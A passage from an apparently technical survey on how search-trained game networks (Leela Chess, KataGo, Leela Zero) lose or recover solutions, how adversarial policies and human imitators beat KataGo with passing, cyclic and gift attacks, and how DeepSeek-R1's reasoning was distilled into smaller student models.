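The network's value estimates also suggest that its look-ahead is incomplete. In forgotten puzzles, it gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% and a losing chance of 36.3%. After the solution's first move, the estimated winning chance rises to 75.6%. The full network therefore does not evaluate the position as won until that move has been played, even if an earlier layer ranked the move first.

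### Steering against cautious play

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to "safety priors", where "safety" means cautious chess, such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats, rather than AI safety. They used evaluation terms from an older version of Stockfish to calculate how each layer's preferred moves would affect king safety and threats, and found that later layers increasingly favored defensive moves over aggressive ones. In 63.4% of the puzzles where the network loses the solution, it still ranks that solution first just before the final step of the last layer.

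To test the explanation, they changed the activations directly, a method called steering. They used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that makes the network put more emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the penultimate layer's activations in the opposite direction, by half the activations' average size.

This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the setting. On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network newly solved 519 and newly failed 129, raising its solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

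The result supports the explanation, but steering does more than uncover solutions the network has already found. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved. Attacking more readily helps in puzzles but could harm play in ordinary games, as training on puzzle solutions did for the network of Miłosz and colleagues.

The published percentages imply that in about 450 of the student's roughly 1,140 failures on ordinary puzzles, an earlier layer had the full solution but later layers overrode it. In the other 60%, no layer had the full solution.

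### The training target was right

Visit counts are an imperfect target, so they might explain the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every puzzle with its original training settings. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits. In forgotten puzzles, the solution received 93.1% of the visits on average and ranked first 99.4% of the time.

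| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search's probability for the solution (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Penultimate layer's probability (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Final layer's probability (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Penultimate layer's cross-entropy with the target (nats) | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Final layer's cross-entropy with the target (nats) | 2.22 | 0.52 |

If these positions had come up in training, the objective would have favored the right move, so the loss comes from the student and not from the teacher's targets. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions probably never came up, and that the network applied a preference that works well in its training games to positions where it fails.

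The cross-entropies show why training would favor such a preference. The final layer lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.50 nats on a solved puzzle and raises it by about 0.51 nats on a forgotten one. If these figures are typical, the final layer lowers the average loss whenever positions like the solved puzzles outnumber those like the forgotten ones.

The search overcomes the solution's low probability partly because Leela's training settings score every untried move at the root as a certain win, so the search tries each legal move at least once. After that first visit, the solution's high value estimate usually leads the search to visit it again.

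### Restoring the search

Sandmann and colleagues then let the engine search with its normal playing settings. In a second version, they replaced the final layer's move probabilities with those of the penultimate layer but left the value estimate unchanged. They counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the correct first move.

| Puzzles | Source of move probabilities | 1 node | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
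|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Penultimate layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Penultimate layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The 0% and 100% at one node follow from how the puzzles were selected. Search solves nearly all the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more nodes when it uses the final layer. With the penultimate layer's probabilities, the engine solves 75.3% of them at 8 nodes, while the normal network needs about 32 nodes to do as well. At 800 nodes, the normal network still misses 2.2%, compared with 1.4% when the engine uses the penultimate layer.

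On solved puzzles, the final layer's advantage almost vanishes by 32 nodes of search. The layer is most useful when the student plays alone, with no search to correct its mistakes.

### Ladders in Leela Zero

Go ladders are a clearer example of a shortcut replacing a long calculation. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) studied Leela Zero, an open reproduction of AlphaGo Zero that, unlike KataGo, receives no precomputed information about ladders. Du used 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a "ladder breaker" on one of them, a defending stone in the path of the chase. The typical probability of continuing the ladder was 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

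Most of this difference passes through a small part of the network. Leela Zero has 40 blocks of layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks reproduced 79.9% of the breaker's effect. Information can travel only two points per block in each direction, and in Du's example the network registers the breaker about as early as this limit allows. That speed suggests the network checks the ladder's path for a stone instead of playing out the chase move by move.

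The channel also reacts almost identically when the attacking stones no longer form a ladder, so other parts of the network must recognize the ladder. The network judged ladders much less accurately when they were shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used. Du attributes the errors on long ladders to the rarity of such ladders in training, since players seldom play a ladder out. Errors in actual games may also have other causes, because the experiments used artificial boards and mainly one of the four directions a ladder can run.

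### Planning without a search teacher

Networks can learn to plan without a search to imitate, so look-ahead in a student may not have come from its teacher. Experiments on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, show this in networks that learned by trial and error. Before each move, these networks run the same three layers three times, and they carry their activations over to the next move.

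Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) used probes to read the network's planned route for each box. The plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and they improved when the network had to wait five steps before moving. To show that the plans guide behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's activations to favor the long one. When they altered the most responsive layer, the network took the longer walking route in 98.8% of levels and the longer box route in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% after random alterations of similar size.

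*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network forms plans that predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced part of the planning method to individual weights. Some of these weights extend a route one square at a time. Negative activations at obstacles travel back along a route and erase its last steps. Clearing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold routes cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

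This is a fuller account of an internal planning method than anyone has given for Leela, but it describes networks that play a game with simple local rules and no opponent. Those networks can also do more computation by waiting, while the Leela network has only its 15 layers, however hard the position is.

### What an evaluator can infer

An evaluator cannot tell from signs of look-ahead which move the student will play. Jenner and colleagues found these signs in puzzles that the network solves, and Sandmann and colleagues found much the same signs in puzzles that it fails. A wrong move also does not prove that the student cannot find the right one. A small change to the activations recovers most forgotten solutions, so a test of outputs alone can underestimate what a modified student could do.

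Intermediate layers are not a reliable source of better answers either. Playing the penultimate layer's choice would fix about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues could identify the forgotten solutions only because the puzzles came with answers. Without a known answer, one cannot tell from a disagreement between layers which layer is right. Running the teacher's search on the same position is a more direct check, and studying the internals can then help explain a discrepancy.

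It is uncertain how far this extends beyond chess. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested their causes in only one, and they have not identified the mechanism behind its bias towards cautious moves. They cite studies of language models in which late layers override correct answers after false examples in the prompt or under pressure to agree with the user. They also suggest that such errors could be harder to correct in reasoning models. Leela's search can shift towards a move the policy rates as unlikely once the move's value estimate is high, whereas a model that samples whole chains of reasoning finds correct ones only at the rate set by its own probabilities.

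## Adversarial attacks on Go programs with and without search

Researchers have trained programs to steer games towards positions that KataGo handles badly. These programs are otherwise weak at Go, yet they beat KataGo almost every time. One attack works only if KataGo uses little or no search, while another usually works even if KataGo uses ten million visits per move.

### Training an opponent against one program

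*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned by AlphaZero's method, except that it played its training games against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves in those games, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

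The adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero's search uses the program's own network to model the opponent. The attacker therefore needs to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but does not need to see its weights. A fast version of the search samples each reply from KataGo's policy, so it models KataGo without search even when the real opponent searches. A more accurate version runs a KataGo search for every reply, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

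The adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game. When it began to win often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. For the attack that works against search, Wang and colleagues then raised KataGo's visits in steps to 131,072 per move. The adversary's own network is small, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation as one by KataGo's network.

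Training of this kind rewards the adversary only for reaching positions in which KataGo goes wrong, so a person who does not make the same mistake can exploit the adversary's weak moves elsewhere. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat both of the main adversaries. The stronger one played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In the novice's games, the adversaries used KataGo's network to predict human replies. This may have handicapped them, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much.

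### The passing attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, every stone stays on the board, and an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones.

The passing adversary secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board. By human standards, KataGo has already won. But when KataGo's network passes, the adversary passes too, and the scattered stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

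In another 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, although KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they are so unlike its training games.

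Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that KataGo would have won the games it lost to Wang and colleagues' adversary under the usual human scoring. That is true, but KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, including a version of the ones used in these games, and receives the current rules as an input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the settings that make it play for human scoring.

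A very short search gives KataGo most of the protection it needs. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of games when the adversary used a low-compute search that modelled it poorly, and 88% when the adversary used a search that modelled it accurately. Most of the apparent protection at 8 visits therefore came from the attacker's poor model of KataGo. With 16 visits, even the accurate search won only 8% of games, and with 32 or more, the attack stopped working. A short search is enough because the loss is only two moves away. If both players pass, the game ends, and the search receives the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

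Much cruder opponents also beat the network without search. One that played at random among the outermost free points of the board won 45% of its games as White. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. With 4 or more visits of search, both networks were much harder to beat in this way. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the later network plays at the level of a weak professional against normal opponents, so its rating does not reflect this weakness.

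The passing attack fails if KataGo is forbidden to pass until its only remaining moves lie inside territory it cannot lose. With this rule, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. The rule barely affects KataGo's strength in normal games, but it creates a new weakness in positions where passing is correct and any other move loses stones.

### An attack on AlphaZero's passing that survived search

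The passing adversary trained only against KataGo without search, so its failure at 32 visits does not rule out a similar attack designed for a program that searches. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues had already found such an attack against their own version of AlphaZero (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2020). Their method, approximate best response, also trains an adversary against a fixed program, and the adversary itself uses search. Its results give a lower bound on the program's exploitability, which is how much worse the program does against its best possible opponent than perfect play would.

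In Go, the opponent learned to avoid passing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero evaluated its position as winning, passed, and lost when the board was scored as it stood. The attack worked at every number of simulations that Timbers and colleagues tried, although the opponent took much longer to find it when AlphaZero searched more. Wang and colleagues write that, in a 2022 version of the study, the opponent won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human.

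Timbers and colleagues examined AlphaZero's search. The network gave passing a very low prior, so the search did not explore it until the end of the game. The network then gave the position after a pass a value of 1.0, a certain win, so the search kept returning to that move. In one case, more visits lowered the average value to 0.23, close to a loss, but passing had already collected so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

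The same method was less successful in chess, where it beat an AlphaZero program trained for 50,000 steps but not versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues think that the opponent never won a game it could have learned from. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the later versions had no exploitable flaw, and there is little basis for extending the findings on Go to other games.

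### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then turned on the passing rule and trained a new adversary. It found a different attack, which works in three stages:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up to form a ring.
2. Over many moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo often plays elsewhere.
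3. The adversary takes away the ring's last liberties and captures all of its stones at once.

KataGo can usually save itself by capturing the small group inside the ring, which even someone who has played for only a few months might see. In one typical game, the adversary began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have escaped with a simple move until move 189. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game like this, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures its stones.

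| KataGo's visits per move | Passing attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 15% (cheap model) or 88% (accurate) | – |
| 16 | 8% (accurate model) | – |
| 4,096 | – | 95.7% with the passing rule, 97.3% without |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

The passing attack works mainly against the student, because KataGo's search largely prevents the failure it exploits, while the cyclic attack works against both student and teacher. KataGo needs only about 128 visits per move to be stronger than any human, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The cyclic attack's win rates at one and ten million visits are based on 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the drop from its win rate at 4,096 visits is too large for that.

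David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suggested that the network may count the same liberties repeatedly as information travels around the ring, and so rate the ring as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this mechanism, but the ring itself clearly affects KataGo's evaluations. Wang and colleagues built pairs of boards in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but didn't affect the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

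#### People can copy it

Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, plus query access to KataGo's network, but a person can use the attack without either. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest KataGo program available on KGS, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

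The trained adversary won less often against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the weakness, so finding the attack was much harder than repeating it.

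### Why more search does not repair the error

A search corrects the network when it reaches positions that the network evaluates differently, or the end of the game. The cyclic attack delays both. If the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning after every possible move, the value term in the search formula is the same for all moves, so the visits follow the network's priors. If the move that saves the ring has a prior of 0.1%, a search of 1,600 visits tries it about once. That visit also returns 99%, so it does not lead the search to visit the move more often.

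The search could also discover the danger by following a careless move until the adversary captures the ring. But all of the adversary's replies look equally hopeless, so visits again follow the priors. Suppose, for illustration, that the capture takes three accurate moves by the adversary and that the network gives each a probability of 5%. If KataGo's own replies do not interfere, about one visit in 8,000 reaches the capture. If the capture takes four accurate moves, about one in 160,000 does. When a visit does reach the capture, its result is at first averaged with thousands of others.

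To measure how much search KataGo needs, Wang and colleagues took games that it had lost with 1,600 visits. In each, an expert found the last position from which it could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first:

| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 10 positions | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
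| Solved, of 6 positions three moves from capture | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Search helps, but it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of visits to find a danger only three moves away. The last of the six positions needed more than a million visits. The two sets are small, and the expert chose the ten positions partly because they had clear right and wrong moves.

The adversary also learned to make the danger harder to find. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when an earlier version of the adversary beat it at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before the capture when the final version beat it at ten million. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

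A search of one or two thousand visits, as in KataGo's training, would often teach the network the losing move in these positions. Rings seldom occur in normal play, so the network had few chances to learn from games in which it lost a ring.

### Adding stones that should not matter

Lan and colleagues tested an attack that changes the board instead of playing a game. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones inside territory that already belonged to one side. A stronger search of 800 simulations had to show that the stones barely affected the chance of winning. The attack succeeded if the program under test chose a good move before the change and a clearly losing one afterwards.

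With two extra stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search and at least 58% of the time against programs that searched with 50 simulations. In one position, KataGo correctly chose a move that killed a large white group, but after the change it saved four of its own stones instead. The network now gave the right move such a low prior that 50 simulations were not enough to show how good it was. Amateur players confirmed that the program's choice was obviously inferior in 90% of the examples they checked.

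The 58% success rate is the share of recorded games in which the attack could find a suitable position, not an estimate of how often KataGo makes such mistakes. Wang and colleagues add that the altered record makes KataGo appear to have just played a pointless move, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. The experiment is therefore better treated as a test of the network than as a realistic threat. It suggests that a short search corrects some of these errors but leaves many in place.

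### Training KataGo on positions from the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a cyclic attack under way as starting points for 0.08% of its training games. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games with 100,000 visits.

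Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest with later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. Several of them had also worked on the original attack. The table gives the win rates of their newly trained adversaries:

| Defended program | Type of attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
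| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by the ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by a separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

KataGo's developers could defend against each attack once they knew about it. In February 2024, they added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary with the larger ring, which took 9% as much computation as training KataGo, including the computation used to train the adversary it started from. All the cyclic attacks look alike to a person, and the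 same defence works against each, but KataGo's network seems to learn them separately. The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, and they did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers began to release that month.

#### The gift attack

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo adds a stone that lets the adversary capture two at once. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that this would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo loses two stones without capturing anything in return, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network makes this mistake even though one of its inputs marks moves that the repetition rule forbids.

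More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against the cyclic attack, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could copy this attack against KataGo without search, but failed when KataGo used 256 and 512 visits. The punishment always comes a few moves after the losing move, so a deep enough search will find it. In a cyclic attack, the attacker can delay the capture so that KataGo has to look further ahead. Pelrine copied the cyclic attack with the larger ring against KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

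### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their first defence, Tseng and colleagues started with a KataGo network from 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. After nine rounds, KataGo was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits, but still far stronger than any human.

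Each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it had at least 16 visits per move. The final version lost 59% of games at 4,096 visits to the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions and with less than 5% as much computation as the final version, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks on a long search harder to find but did not rule them out. Training the nine adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the nine versions of KataGo, which limited how many variations KataGo could learn from.

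#### A different type of network

The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional layer combines information from nearby points, while a transformer layer can connect distant parts of the board directly. If the cyclic weakness came from local processing, a transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch on games it played against itself, so it could not have picked up the weakness from KataGo's games. With 65,536 visits, the transformer won two of three games against professionals.

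The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also built an 11 × 11 position that contains a ring of stones and is a win for Black. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's winning chance at 80% on average. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this estimate to 2%. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position fell to 6.5%, so search could correct the error in this small example.

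The result rules out convolution as the sole cause, although a deeper transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

### Defences that depend on search

Testing with search can hide a weakness in the network, as the training of the ninth defended version shows. During this training, KataGo used 300 visits per move and won around 97% of its games against the eighth adversary throughout. When Tseng and colleagues tested it with 8 visits, its win rate rose from 49% at the start of training to 74% at the end. The 300-visit results showed neither this improvement nor how often KataGo still lost with a short search.

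The other rounds followed the same pattern. KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but it still lost a significant share at 16 visits. Every version remained vulnerable at one visit, possibly because KataGo always searched during this training. Its network only had to become accurate enough for a 300-visit search to find the right move, which is easier than finding the move without search.

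KataGo's official training left a smaller gap of the same kind. Against the original adversary, the May 2023 network lost none of 400 games when it searched with 1,600 visits, but 118 of 2,000 without search. A developer who tested the network only with search and then turned search off to save time would have released a player that loses about one game in 17 to this adversary, which plays at a beginner's level.

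## Language models trained on a teacher's reasoning traces

A tree search can also be used as training text if the states it visits, its dead ends and the points where it turns back are written down. Two projects in 2024 trained transformers on such records. Searchformer learned from the steps of A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm. After further training on its own shorter traces, it needed fewer search steps than the A* program that produced its original training data. Stream of Search used a number game called Countdown, and a model trained on whole searches, including mistakes, solved more problems than one trained only on the solution paths. Both projects' models carried out a search in the text they generated, instead of replacing it with a single evaluation as a chess network does.

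The teachers of today's distilled reasoning models do not usually run a tree search. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried one in *DeepSeek-R1*, splitting answers into smaller parts and using a value model to guide a Monte Carlo tree search through them. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so they capped the number at each node, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model to judge partial answers, so the search and the model could not keep improving each other as they do in AlphaZero. They succeeded instead with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers. The model learned to write long traces in which it checks its work, backtracks and tries alternatives.

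A student trained on these traces still does a lot of computation on each question, so it avoids the limit on sequential steps that constrains a chess network without search. But it may fail to learn how to direct that computation by choosing which step to doubt, which alternative to try, and when to stop. Its traces may look like the teacher's even when it has not learned this.

### How DeepSeek trained its students

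DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Guo and colleagues used its reasoning to train six smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters:

1. They collected questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic.
2. They sampled several traces for each question and kept only those that ended in the correct answer. Fixed rules checked many of the answers, and a language model compared others with a reference answer.
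3. They removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.
4. They trained existing open models on the remaining traces for two to three passes through the data.

The dataset contains about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, write the usual training loss for a question q, a trace p and an answer a as

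−Σ log π(pₜ | q, p₍<ₜ₎) − Σ log π(aₖ | q, p, a₍<ₖ₎)

where π is the student's probability for the next token, given everything before it. This is the same kind of loss that AlphaZero uses for its move probabilities, but the target is the single token that the teacher happened to write, with no information about the alternatives. Every context also comes from the teacher's traces, so the student's own mistakes can compound over thousands of tokens.

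The loss weights every token equally. If the decisive idea in a 6,000-token trace takes up 20 tokens, it accounts for 0.3% of the terms in the loss. A student can therefore lower its loss a great deal by learning the teacher's phrasing and routine algebra.

### Scores of teacher and students

The traces came from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, after the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning, rather than from the final model. On the way to the final model, Guo and colleagues also trained a full-size model on the same 800,000 examples, so that model was in effect a student as large as its teacher.

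| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, final | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2,029 |
| Version that wrote the traces | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 1,687 |
| Full-size student | 78.1% | 95.4% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 1,746 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1,633 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,691 |
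| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1,481 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1,189 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | – |

AIME is a hard mathematics contest for school students, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last two columns show competitive programming results.

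The full-size student matched or beat the version that wrote its traces on four of the five tests, so imitating filtered traces loses little performance on these tests when the student is as large as the teacher. The smaller students' losses have more to do with their size and prior knowledge than with imitation. The 32-billion-parameter student trails the version that wrote the traces by 1.4 points on AIME and by 8.6 points on GPQA, where a smaller model may lack the scientific knowledge.

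Most of the loss does not show up on an easy test. The 1.5-billion-parameter student trails the version of the teacher that wrote the traces by 12 points on MATH-500 and by 45 points on the harder AIME.

Some of the loss is in reliability. The 7-billion-parameter student can usually reach the right answer but often misses it on a given attempt, much as a chess network often ranks a puzzle's solution second. Taking the student's most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem raises its score from 55.5% to 83.3%. The same procedure raises the final DeepSeek-R1 from 79.8% to 86.7%, which leaves a gap of one problem on the 30-problem exam.

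Guo and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher (last row of the table). It scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled student of the same size. A longer run might have improved its score, but the distilled student might also have improved with reinforcement learning, which it did not receive.

### Which sentences come from the teacher

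On a new problem, a distilled student might reason as its teacher would or as it did before distillation. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of reasoning in three distilled models. The models answered each AIME problem 16 times and each GPQA question 8 times. Liu and colleagues then calculated the probability of every sentence in these answers, given the same context, under the teacher (T), the student before distillation (S) and the distilled student (D). To make long and short sentences comparable, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

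They then sorted the sentences, using two thresholds, α and β:

- **Shared:** all three probabilities lie within α of each other.
- **Teacher:** T exceeds S by more than β.
- **Student:** S exceeds T by more than β.
- **Boosted:** T and S are similar, but D differs from at least one of them by more than α.

If β is 0.1, a sentence counts as a teacher sentence when, for example, its probability is 0.60 under the teacher, 0.35 under the original student and 0.65 under the distilled student.

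On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output, so less than a third came from the student's old habits that the teacher does not share. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyze the question and plan. Part of that early peak is trivial, because the marker that opens the reasoning counts as a sentence and the original student hardly ever produces it.

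Correct answers from the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 contained more teacher sentences and fewer boosted sentences than wrong answers did. Liu and colleagues interpret boosted sentences as habits that the teacher and the original student already shared and that distillation strengthened, not always for the better. Their rule cannot confirm this, because it also counts a sentence as boosted when its probability is 0.1 under both the teacher and the original student and 0.7 under the distilled student. Neither the teacher nor the original student was likely to write such a sentence, so some boosted sentences may be products of distillation.

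Liu and colleagues tested whether teacher sentences help by selecting, for each training question, the teacher answer that contained the most of them. Across four teacher-student pairs, this raised the average score on four mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.5 points over random selection. The method also tends to select longer answers, which may account for part of the gain.

### Matching effort to difficulty

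Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy 2024 competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A student that had learned to direct its reasoning should also write more when a problem is harder.

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including all six DeepSeek students, on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems. They correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of the time people took on the same problems.

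| Models | Correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning training | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Six comparable models without distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students wrote about as much as the teacher overall but distributed the effort differently. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hu and colleagues found that the correlation between student and teacher trace lengths was only 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the undistilled models. The difference between the two correlations is weak evidence, since it could well be due to chance (p = 0.09).

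Hu and colleagues explain the result with a "linear inflation law", under which a student's answers become about 2.44 times as long as before, whatever the difficulty. This cannot hold for every problem, because multiplying every length by the same factor only adds a constant to its logarithm, which would have left the correlation unchanged, and the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34. The factor comes from averages of tokens per correct answer, and the lengths of individual traces must have changed less regularly.

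The claim that distillation made the students worse than they were before also needs qualification. Hu and colleagues compared all six students with instruction-trained models, but according to Guo and colleagues, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from one. The other five were compared with models related to the ones they started from. Hu and colleagues also had every model choose its most probable token at each step. Guo and colleagues avoid this setting because it makes long reasoning repetitive, and repetition could lengthen some traces for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

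### Better answers, worse steps

A trace can lead to the right answer and still contain false statements. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of medical exam questions written by DeepSeek-V3.2. They split the explanations on 1,273 test questions into steps and had another language model judge each step for factual errors. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and was told to ignore style and confidence.

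Training raised the student's accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers. But the share of its steps that the judge considered wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. Even on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share of steps judged wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

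Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and tests:

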